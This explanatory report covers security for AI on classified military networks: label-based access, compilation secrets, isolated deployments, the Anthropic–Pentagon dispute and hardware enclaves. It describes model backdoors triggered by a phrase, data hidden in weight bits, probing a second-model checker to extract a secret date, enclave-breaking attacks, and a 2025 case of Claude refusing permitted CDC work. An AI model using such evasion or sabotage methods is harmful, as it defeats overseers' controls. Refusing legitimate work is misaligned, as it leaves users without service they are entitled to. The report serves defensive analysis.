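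Prudentia lets a user declare a piece of untrusted data safe, but it has no similar command for lowering the secrecy of data. Kolluri and colleagues left one out because the decision to release data depends on the situation, and a person should therefore approve each release separately. In the military, that person would also need clearance for everything in the agent's context.

### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

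The combined label can also be too low. An answer that combines two unclassified documents is always labelled unclassified, but US rules allow for a collection being more sensitive than its parts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), which applies the 2009 executive order at the space agency NASA, provides that a compilation of unclassified items may be classified if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

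Suppose someone on an unclassified network asks an assistant which unit at a certain base will go overseas next. The assistant finds vaccination appointments for 600 soldiers in one battalion, an order for buses on 13 May, and a reservation for a large berth at Port Linden on 14 May. It answers that the battalion will probably sail from Port Linden that day. No document contains this conclusion, and it could meet the conditions for classification. The formula still labels it unclassified, so the software lets anyone on the network read it.

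The rule existed long before language models. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, reports that under an earlier order with the same provision, the head of the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. Compilations have since become easier to make. A post on a Canisius University blog notes that older software for drawing inferences used a limited set of rules written by people, who could check that those rules would not produce classified conclusions. A language model has no such list of rules to check, and human reviewers could not read every answer it might give.

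Some specialists think the rule addresses the problem too late. A text on the Federation of American Scientists website argues that if a compilation reveals a secret, officials should have classified at least one of the items that reveal it. In the example, they could classify the berth reservation as Secret, and the formula would then label the assistant's answer Secret without a special rule for compilations.

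This works only if someone foresees the combination, and a library of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Classifying every item that might contribute to a secret would also hide much ordinary information from the people who need it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification of Compilations of Information* warns that classification always has costs, so officials should reserve it for information that warrants protection and that they can keep from an adversary.

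### Inspecting data that crosses between networks

The military keeps a separate network for each classification level, with no ordinary connection between them. A cross-domain solution is an approved device or service that inspects data and moves it between these networks. If data only needs to travel one way, engineers can use a data diode, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. They use a guard to check traffic. This program compares each file with a set of rules, then passes it, rejects it or refers it to a person.

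Guards work best on data with a fixed format. A ship's position report might contain a ship number, a latitude, a longitude, a time and one of four fuel states. A guard can confirm that the report has these fields and no others, that the ship is on an approved list and that the position is rounded to the nearest degree. Engineers can also calculate the most information each field could carry, which is two bits for the fuel state.

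Free text is much harder to inspect. A guard can search a paragraph for classification markings or for phrases such as "Port Linden" and "14 May", and it can strip out comments and hidden text. But it would miss "the ships go two weeks into May", and no list of forbidden phrases could cover every way of saying this. Even text that never mentions a secret can give it away, as the stories about lighthouse keepers did. Releasing free text therefore usually requires a reviewer who is cleared for the higher network and understands the subject. Such a reviewer could not keep up with an assistant that writes thousands of answers a day.

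Model weights are even harder to review before a transfer. A guard can check a weight file's size and format and confirm who signed it, but a reviewer cannot read the weights to find out which facts the model has memorised, and questioning the model might reveal only some of them.

Someone could also hide data in the weights deliberately. Engineers can often round 16-bit weights to 8 bits with little loss of quality, so the last binary digit of each weight has little effect on the answers. In a model with 8 billion weights, those last digits could hold a gigabyte, roughly the text of a thousand long novels. A spy or a malicious program could store stolen files there, and the model would still seem to work normally.

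These difficulties matter much less when a model trained on unclassified data moves to a higher network, as the Air Force plans, because the model contains no secrets for a guard to find. A data diode can carry the file up. The main danger is sabotage. The file might contain malicious code, or someone might have trained the model to give bad answers when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Engineers can scan for the code and store the weights in a format that cannot run programs, but they have no reliable way to find the hidden training. A valid signature does not rule out sabotage either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that signatures in general establish where something came from, not whether it is safe.

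Moving a model trained on compartment A's reports to a less classified network would mean lowering its label, which has no sound basis because no inspection can show that the reports left no trace in the model. Engineers could instead send down the training program and its settings, which are short enough for a reviewer to read, and repeat the training on less classified data. The new model would benefit from any improvement in the training method, but not from what the old model learned from the reports.

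### When an objection reveals the secret

The Canisius University post considers a proposal to have a second model check free-text answers. A model on a Secret network would be connected to one at Top Secret, which would judge whether each answer was too sensitive. If the Top Secret model replied that an answer contained Top Secret information, the reply itself would confirm the secret on the Secret network. The post concludes that staff would immediately have to take the Secret model offline and begin cleaning the machine.

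A curious user could exploit such a checker. Suppose the supply clerk suspects that a convoy will leave in May and asks the assistant to draft 31 notices, each giving a different date. The checker approves 30 and blocks the one for 14 May, so the clerk learns the date. If the checker blocks any draft that includes the right date, the clerk can put half the remaining dates in each notice and find the date with five drafts instead of 31.

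Limiting the number of objections is more effective than hiding the checker's reasons or blocking some harmless drafts at random. After one or two objections, the system could stop answering questions on the subject and alert a cleared officer. Each objection would still release a little information, as a covert channel does. Hiding the reasons doesn't help, because the clerk can see which drafts never arrive. If the checker blocked some harmless drafts at random, the clerk could submit each draft several times and see which was always blocked.

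Alternatively, the checker could have access only to information the reader is allowed to see. It could then look for classification markings and apply unclassified guidance without leaking restricted information, but it would not recognise the convoy's date.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

These controls all start from the labels that people put on documents, and the Pentagon now wants AI to help with the labeling. On 5 October 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a small deployment is due within six months. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026)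 reported that the roll-out was under way.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is the first ruling that a fact is secret, as opposed to a marking copied from an existing document. A DoD manual from January 2025 gives these decisions to designated officials, who also write the guides that other staff follow when they mark documents. Feinberg's phrase leaves it unclear whether ACME will only record the officials' decisions or also propose them.

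Feinberg's memo argues that current procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap vital data in separate systems. An Air Force notice from August says that hundreds of officials make original classification decisions with outdated software, causing many errors and frequent overclassification. It also mentions a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* says the Air Force wants the system to support a program that links sensors and commanders across all the services, because manual classification is too slow for sharing data in combat.

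Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Lawrence that the memo is right about overclassification. Automation could help correct labels that are too high or too low, and he thinks most of the information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he worries that AI could also make mistakes faster, and that nobody would notice before the information had been shared. If ACME mislabelled 1% of the backlog, 1.4 million pages would have the wrong label, and the search filters described earlier would rely on those labels.

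Faster sharing could also send more material to allies with weaker security, and an adversary might steal it from them. Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

Wallin is also concerned about aggregation, in which an adversary pieces together a secret from separate declassified items. Faster declassification would supply more of these items. In principle, an AI system could look for such combinations across millions of pages, which no human classifier could do. But to recognise a secret that spans compartments A and B, it would have to read both, and its label would rise to (Top Secret, {A, B}). A warning not to release an unclassified page would then carry that label too, and the system could not explain it to the clerk about to release the page.

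## How do isolated government deployments keep queries and data from the AI company?

An isolated deployment is a copy of a model on government-accredited servers with no connection to the company that built it. The company hands over the weights, and the military and its contractors run the deployment, so questions, documents and answers stay on government systems. Under some agreements, the company still has cleared staff or monitoring software inside the secure system, which may give it access to part of the traffic. Isolation from the company also does not separate one military unit's data from another's.

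### One question from Desk A

German notes that a document uploaded to an ordinary commercial chatbot might end up in future training data or in a temporary cache that the provider can see. The Pentagon avoided this with Claude by having two other companies host it. Under a 2024 deal, Palantir ran the secure software platform and Amazon Web Services ran the cloud. Suppose an analyst at Desk A uses such a system to ask when the convoy leaves Port Linden.

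1. The analyst types the question on a Top Secret network. The military controls the network and decides who may log in.
2. The question goes to an access platform, the software that connects users to models and runs the document search. Palantir builds the platform, and the military sets the permissions.
3. The platform passes the context to servers in an accredited cloud, which Amazon operates.
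4. A copy of Claude on those servers calculates the answer. Anthropic trained the model but cannot reach this copy.
5. The platform shows the analyst the answer, then logs or deletes the exchange according to the military's rules.
6. Months later, Anthropic may supply a newer model. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test it before it replaces the old one.

Anthropic takes part only in the last step. But each query passes through Palantir's software and Amazon's machines, so the military has to trust those companies instead. Anyone who runs a server can in principle read its memory while the model is working. Engineers hope to prevent this with hardware enclaves, which use attestation to show what code they are running.

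### What the approvals cover

The cloud in step 3 has an impact level, which limits how sensitive the data on it may be. The highest is level 7, for Top Secret data. The level does not determine which users may read a particular document, since a level 7 cloud can hold reports from both desks' compartments. Whether the AI company can read the questions depends on the contract and on who runs the software, not on the impact level.

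The company needs its own facility clearance to support classified projects. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it one at the Top Secret level, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Each program also needs permission to run on a network, and military organisations do not have to accept one another's decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns* reports that the Army blocked NIPRGPT, an experimental Air Force chatbot, from its networks in April 2025. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology official who made the decision, said the block was partly about having clear rules for using real Army data. Two units may therefore be unable to share a model even when one has approved it.

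### What Anthropic can do after delivery

The most detailed public account of a supplier's powers comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon for designating the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's only role in deploying a model on military systems is to provide it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The weights do not change on their own, and Anthropic cannot update them like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one.

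Much of this evidence comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the company could not interfere. But government lawyers had strong reason to rebut him and offered no evidence to do so. They eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

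The military's version of the model, Claude Gov, also gives Anthropic less oversight than the public version. On the public service, software looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the software only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Any refusals Anthropic trains into the model remain in the deployed weights, but the company cannot check whether they work in practice.

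Anthropic's remaining safeguard was its usage policy, which contained the two limits that the Pentagon rejected. The policy was only a contract term, and Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly whether the military complied. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

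### The Pentagon's fear of sabotage

The Pentagon warned in a March 2026 filing that Anthropic might still disable its technology, or change the model's behaviour, before or during combat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had made a similar argument in a memo that called Claude a "black box" under the control of a hostile party.

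On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the final ruling, the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not accept this as grounds for the designation. It reasoned that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

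The worry that a model could contain hidden sabotage is reasonable, even though the case against Anthropic was weak. Isolation stops a model from sending data back to the company, but it cannot remove harmful behaviour already in the weights when the model is delivered. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, then compares its behaviour with earlier results and human answers. These tests could miss hidden sabotage in any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

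### OpenAI's larger role

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement gives the company more control over how its models run on classified networks. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), the models run only in the cloud, inside a "safety stack" of safeguards that OpenAI operates. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that can flag text that appears to break a rule, and OpenAI may update them. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

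OpenAI argues that this arrangement lets it independently verify that the military respects its limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It refuses to put its models on computers in the field, where someone might use them to power autonomous weapons. Keeping the models in the cloud also lets requests pass through OpenAI's safeguards before they reach the model.

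A classifier that checks how the military uses a model presumably has to process the questions or the answers. OpenAI has not said whether its staff see the results. The classifier could block a request inside the classified cloud without alerting anyone, or it could alert a cleared OpenAI researcher. A researcher investigating an alert might then read part of a secret query, even though the query never left the secure system. Anthropic's staff could not read Claude Gov queries this way.

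OpenAI's contract may specify whether the company can see queries and data, but the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section before releasing the contract to The Intercept. A released clause allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

When OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal, it intended to enforce its limits partly through technical systems that it still planned to build, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that OpenAI was also not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. However, an earlier government version of ChatGPT could run on Microsoft's cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

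OpenAI and Anthropic have each criticised the other's approach. OpenAI argues that other companies weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo published by The Information. Outsiders cannot judge from the published terms who is right. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* argues that OpenAI needs to release more information if it wants the public to believe the safeguards are meaningful.

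### Ask Sage, Microsoft and Google

Ask Sage's access platform works with models from several companies. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the platform tags each piece of data, links it to a user and tracks who may see it. He said it can run on anything from a large cloud to equipment that fits in a backpack, including on networks with no outside connection. The platform is authorised for Secret and Top Secret data.

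Users load their documents once and can then question them with different models. Changing suppliers is easier because the documents and permissions stay in place. But the platform has to handle every question in readable form, so its operator needs at least as much trust as the AI company would. A platform's ownership and leadership can also change. German reports that the analytics company BigBear.ai bought Ask Sage for $250 million in November 2025, and that Chaillan left three months later.

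Microsoft and Google sell cloud services that can run without a connection to the outside world. Both companies have 2026 agreements covering the Pentagon's classified networks, but the terms are still secret. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed little about the contracts beyond their permission for all "lawful operational use" and asked for the full text (Warren (2026)). It is also unclear who operates the servers, which matters because it could determine who can read the data. If Google's cleared staff run a disconnected cloud, they might be able to read its data, but Google would have no such access if it handed the equipment over to the military.

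| Arrangement | Can the AI company see queries? | Can it change or disable the model? | Does it place cleared staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov on partner platforms | No | No, but it can supply a replacement | It has a facility clearance, but its deployment role is limited to supplying the model |
| OpenAI's 2026 agreement | Its classifiers check use, but what its staff see is not public | It can update the safeguards, but any power to disable the model is not public | Yes, engineers and safety researchers |
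| Commercial models through Ask Sage | Depends on who hosts the model | Depends on who hosts the model | Not public |
| Microsoft's and Google's 2026 agreements | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### What isolation costs

Isolation keeps the military's queries private, but it also prevents the company from monitoring them for misuse. The military could monitor its own use, for instance by reading Claude Gov's risk scores, but then the organisation checking for misuse would be the one that might be misusing the model.

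The Pentagon thinks the government should decide how to use the model, within the law. In a February 2026 meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Michael also objected that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for exceptions to its limits. Such a call could reveal a secret operation, which isolating the model is meant to prevent.

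Some critics of the Pentagon's AI contracts also dislike companies setting the limits. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over decisions in war that are ultimately the responsibility of states.

Anthropic answers that its limits concern what the model can do reliably. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company says it has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two could not agree.

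Isolation also makes it harder to fix faults. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. After Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its work. On an isolated network, Anthropic would learn of such a fault only if the military reported it. The prompt that triggered the fault might be too secret to send, so engineers would have to reproduce the problem with an invented one. If the fix changed the weights, the new model would need another round of testing.

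An isolated copy can also fall behind newer models. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week. He thought the Pentagon was wrong to rely on only one, because troops would have been worse off if its maker had not kept up (Vincent). Using several suppliers reduces that risk, but each new model needs its own testing. One advantage of a fixed copy is that nobody can change its behaviour remotely after the tests.

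### If the company helps train on secrets

If the Pentagon goes ahead with its plan to have AI companies train models on classified data, the companies' staff might need to see information that isolated deployments normally keep from them. For example, if the loss suddenly rose during training, an engineer would want to look at the documents the model had just processed.

The engineer would need approval for compartment A to do this for Desk A's model. Someone who helped both desks would need approval for both compartments and could then carry information between them. To reduce the number of people with such access, the company could develop its training software on invented reports, then send it to cleared military staff to run. The staff could describe most faults to the company without quoting a document.

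Owning the classified data does not necessarily give the Pentagon ownership of the weights trained on it. The weights would contain both the company's commercial secrets and the military's classified ones. Even if the company owned them, it could not take them to its offices. The Pentagon might hold the only copy but lack the right to keep using it after the contract ended. The contract would therefore have to specify who may copy the weights, how long the military may run them and who must destroy them.

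Adapters and copies of the model saved during training can contain the same secrets as the finished model, so they must also be kept from the company. The company must not train its next public model on the classified model's answers, because the new weights could then contain secrets. Error reports need inspection too, because an engineer might paste in the prompt that caused a crash. An overall accuracy score is much safer to release than a list of the questions the model got wrong.

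The companies already receive some information without any such training, including the test datasets and mission briefings that their July 2025 contracts allow. Isolating the model does not control what they do with this material, so the contracts and the secrecy rules have to protect it.

### How Desk B's secret can still reach Desk A

Suppose both desks use one isolated model on a Top Secret network. An officer at Desk B builds a custom assistant on the access platform, uploads the plan for a secret exercise and accidentally shares the assistant with everyone on the network. An analyst at Desk A asks the assistant when a ship could use the large berth at Port Linden. It replies that the berth is free all week except on 20 May, when Desk B's exercise begins.

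Desk A has now learned something from compartment B because of a failure in the platform's permissions, even though the AI company saw nothing, no data left the network, and the cloud had the right impact level. A system like Ask Sage's could have stopped the assistant from giving Desk A the plan, but only if someone had labelled the plan correctly and the platform enforced the label whenever anyone used the assistant.

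Logs can leak information in the same direction. Secure systems often delete each session, but Chiulli told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Army needs records of how people use chatbots, partly to answer public requests for government documents. If the platform keeps one log for everyone, a Desk A administrator looking into a fault could read Desk B's questions about the exercise. The military would need a separate log for each label, and anyone who could open both desks' logs would need approval for both compartments.

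## What do hardware enclaves add, and how have they been broken?

A hardware enclave is meant to hide a query from whoever runs the server that answers it. An isolated network keeps Desk A's query inside the government's systems, but someone who controls the server could still read it in memory. Enclaves make this harder, but since 2025 researchers have broken into enclaves on Intel and AMD server processors. Some attacks used a cheap device attached to the memory, and some on AMD processors used only software.

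A hardware enclave is a protected area inside a processor. The military also uses "enclave" to mean a closed-off network, such as a Top Secret cloud, and a server within such a network can run hardware enclaves.

### A protected question, step by step

A model has to work on the unencrypted text of a question, so an ordinary server decrypts the question first. In an enclave, the processor keeps the working memory encrypted and blocks access even by the operating system. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a design for running language models this way. If a Desk A analyst asks such a system when the convoy leaves Port Linden, the operating system can't read the question in the enclave's memory.

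1. Before any question arrives, the server loads a program into the enclave. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. Engineers call this the measurement.
2. The enclave creates a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the public key into an attestation and signs it.
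4. The analyst's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved program. If either is wrong, it sends nothing.
5. The software encrypts the question with the public key. The cloud operator's programs carry it to the enclave but cannot read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the question and encrypts it again for the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode that decrypts data only inside the chip.
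7. The answer returns to the analyst the same way, encrypted outside the two chips.

In another version, a separate key service holds the key that decrypts the question and releases it only to an enclave with the right attestation. The document search also needs protection, because the passages it retrieves are as secret as the question.

Several organisations have built systems like this. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that combines an H100 with an AMD processor and creates new keys for each session. Google Cloud publishes software for both ends of the connection. Cohere, an AI company, uses an independent service to check the attestation before the customer sends any data, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. An isolated military network would need its own copy of that service.

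### What the operator and the model's maker can still learn

The operator carries the encrypted messages, so it can see when each one arrives, where it came from, how long it is and how long the answer takes. A burst of long questions from Desk A at night would suggest that something was happening. The operator may also learn something from how the enclave uses memory. AMD's security bulletin *TDXRay* describes research that traced which small blocks of memory an Intel enclave was using. AMD considers such techniques already known and outside what its own enclaves protect against.

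The program in the enclave determines what the model's maker can see. If it copies every question into a log that the maker can open, the attestation is still valid, because a measurement identifies a program without showing that it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that everyone involved be able to inspect the source code. Each party can also build the program from that code and check that the result matches the one on the server. If only the maker builds it, the customer can't rule out hidden functions.

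Some parts of hardware enclaves remain hard to inspect. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both Cohere and the cloud provider as untrusted, but notes that some of the hardware vendor's firmware is closed-source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's GPU protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

Enclaves do not stop a shared model from leaking Desk A's secrets to Desk B. Both desks are authorised users, so the enclave decrypts their questions and gives them to the same model. But an enclave can make the other defences harder to tamper with, because an attestation can confirm that no administrator has replaced the approved label-checking program running on the server.

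### Keeping the weights from the customer

The same method can let the military use a model without being able to copy its weights. The company encrypts the weights before delivery, and a key service holds the decryption key. When the server starts, the enclave sends the service an attestation containing its public key. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back, so only the enclave can decrypt the weights.

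AI companies have their own reasons to want hardware enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives securing the company's model weights and protecting users' data as the two main reasons for the research. A RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite strongly recommends enclaves for models that would be dangerous if a hostile state stole them, but requires the enclaves to withstand physical attacks.

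Deciding who runs the key service is difficult. If the company runs it, the company could refuse to release the key the next time a server restarts, giving it the kind of off switch the Pentagon feared. An isolated network also could not reach the company's service. If the military runs the service, anyone allowed to edit its rules for releasing the key could use them to obtain the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore consider the company's protection broken if another party controls the service and only software rules restrict it. They also describe a version of the service that runs inside the enclave, which is more secure but harder to build.

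The military could protect its own fine-tuned weights the same way. Anyone allowed to edit the release rules for Desk A's adapter would then need approval for compartment A.

### The cost in speed

Enclaves can now be almost as fast as ordinary servers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that enclaves reduced the amount of text Nvidia's B200 GPUs could process by about 1% to 3%. With standard software, the reduction was 30% to 40% because of settings that engineers can change. Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay for each operation the main processor sends to the GPU. This delay matters less when the server answers many questions together. The rest of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

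Protection slows a GPU more when it has to switch between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a single H100 that repeatedly loaded one model and removed another. It handled 45% to 70% more work without protection, so turning protection on reduced its capacity by 31% to 41%. Most of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting each model on its way to the GPU. A platform that offers several companies' models would avoid much of this loss by keeping each model loaded on its own GPU.

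Large models can also reach their maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found this with the larger of its two models, although the loss of speed was fairly stable.

### Attacks on the memory

Intel calls its enclave technologies SGX and TDX, and AMD calls its own SEV-SNP. On server processors, all of them encrypt memory in a way that depends on only three things:

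ciphertext = *E*(key, address, data).

With a fixed key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who records the traffic between processor and memory can spot repeated values and, in some cases, work out what they are. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption with every write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped the safeguard in the server version so that it could protect a terabyte.

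Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited the repetition with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. They built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. On Intel machines with up-to-date security, they recovered a key that lets the holder sign false attestations. They could then pass Nvidia's GPU attestation while running a model with no protection. The analyst's software would detect no problem in step 4 and send the question to the attacker.

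*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, in which an interposer stops chosen updates from reaching the memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encrypting the memory doesn't let the processor detect that an update is missing. On Intel TDX, the researchers read another customer's protected memory and made their own machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they demonstrated the memory read only in TDX's default mode. The forged attestation also works in the stronger optional mode.

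### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks require no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that the Fabricked attack worked every time, giving a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of AMD enclaves and letting it forge attestations. *Mior* (2026) achieved much the same result by interfering with how the processor sends data between its parts. *SKYFALL* recovered enclave data left in the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

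| Attack | Access needed | Technology affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access, with a device costing under €50 | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Protected memory, which attackers could also change |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD enclave |
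| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit with a $159 device, and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Protected memory and forged attestations on Intel TDX |
| Fabricked and *Mior* (2026) | Control of the server's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory and forged attestations |
| *SKYFALL* | Control of the server's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Data from a protected machine |

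An attacker may not have to break the enclave that the user trusts. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack that diverts protected connections. The user's software checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying this check, called attestation, to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

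### How the chip makers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say the companies' enclaves were never meant to resist these physical attacks. AMD's document announces no plans for a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not change the encryption on existing processors. *TEE Anchor*, a September 2026 paper on defending against these attacks, describes waiting for new hardware as unrealistic.

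Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and a related attack by recommending an optional mode that gives some protection against Battering RAM. It also told users to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. AMD has sometimes gone further than its stated limits. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack. SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent software attacks by the host, and AMD gave *SKYFALL* an official vulnerability number.

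### Guarded data centres and captured equipment

A guarded military data centre keeps out most people who might install an interposer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says TEE.fail takes 15 minutes and argues that only the data centre's physical security protects the keys. But guards do not stop insiders, such as a technician who has a Top Secret clearance but no approval for compartment A. An enclave should protect Desk A's questions from that technician, who may be allowed to open the server.

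Assigning hardware and software to different people would make DDRop harder to carry out, because the attack requires both a visit to the machine and control of its software, so two people would have to cooperate. Staff could also inspect new servers, since someone might install an interposer before delivery. Neither measure would stop an administrator from using a software-only attack, so prompt security updates matter even in a well-guarded building.

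A commercial data centre may have good guards, but its customers have less control over who works there than a military has at its own site. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn that a government could force the operator to give it physical access. This concern is serious for a company storing data abroad but less so for a military running its own servers at home.

Captured field equipment is at much greater risk because the enemy can work on it for months. If the server was switched off, its stored weights are still encrypted, and the enemy needs the key. But a server that has to restart without contacting headquarters must carry a way to unlock the weights, and the enemy may be able to use it. The military should therefore treat an enclave in the field as a way to delay an attacker, and use it only for weights whose loss it can accept.

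One captured server could also endanger others, because an attacker who recovered its signing key could make another computer pass as a genuine enclave. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from a list of processors known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly proposes that organisations vouch for their own servers. This should suit armed forces, which already track their equipment and could remove a captured server from the list.

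### Whether the military uses enclaves for classified AI

There is no public evidence that any defence body has approved or fielded hardware enclaves for classified AI. The closest evidence is Microsoft's *Announcing general availability of Azure Confidential Computing (ACC) virtual machines* (2026), which says that enclaves based on AMD SEV-SNP are available at every US government classification level. The March announcement doesn't mention AI or GPUs, or name any agency that uses the service. Fabricked and *Mior* both attacked SEV-SNP, though the risk to Microsoft's servers depends on which processors they use and which updates they have.

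Fortanix also advertises enclaves covering both processors and GPUs for defence networks with no outside connection, and AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) promotes enclaves to government agencies. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) drafted guidance for the standards agency NIST on enclaves in the cloud, *Hardware-Enabled Security*, but NIST is a civilian body and does not approve military systems. The May approval of eight companies' AI for classified networks, reported by Breaking Defense, concerns where the models may run and does not show that their servers use enclaves.

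### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware, because the server never decrypts the question. In one simple scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces the encrypted form of their sum:

*E*(3) × *E*(4) = *E*(7).

The server can do this without learning any of the three numbers, and only the user can decrypt the result. An interposer would record only encrypted data. But a language model needs billions of additions and multiplications for each token, and more complicated operations too, and the schemes that can handle all of them are very slow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the method was not yet mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed required.

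A zero-knowledge proof can also show that an answer came from a particular model, without relying on an attestation. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* reports that these proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. At a 1,000-fold slowdown, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours.
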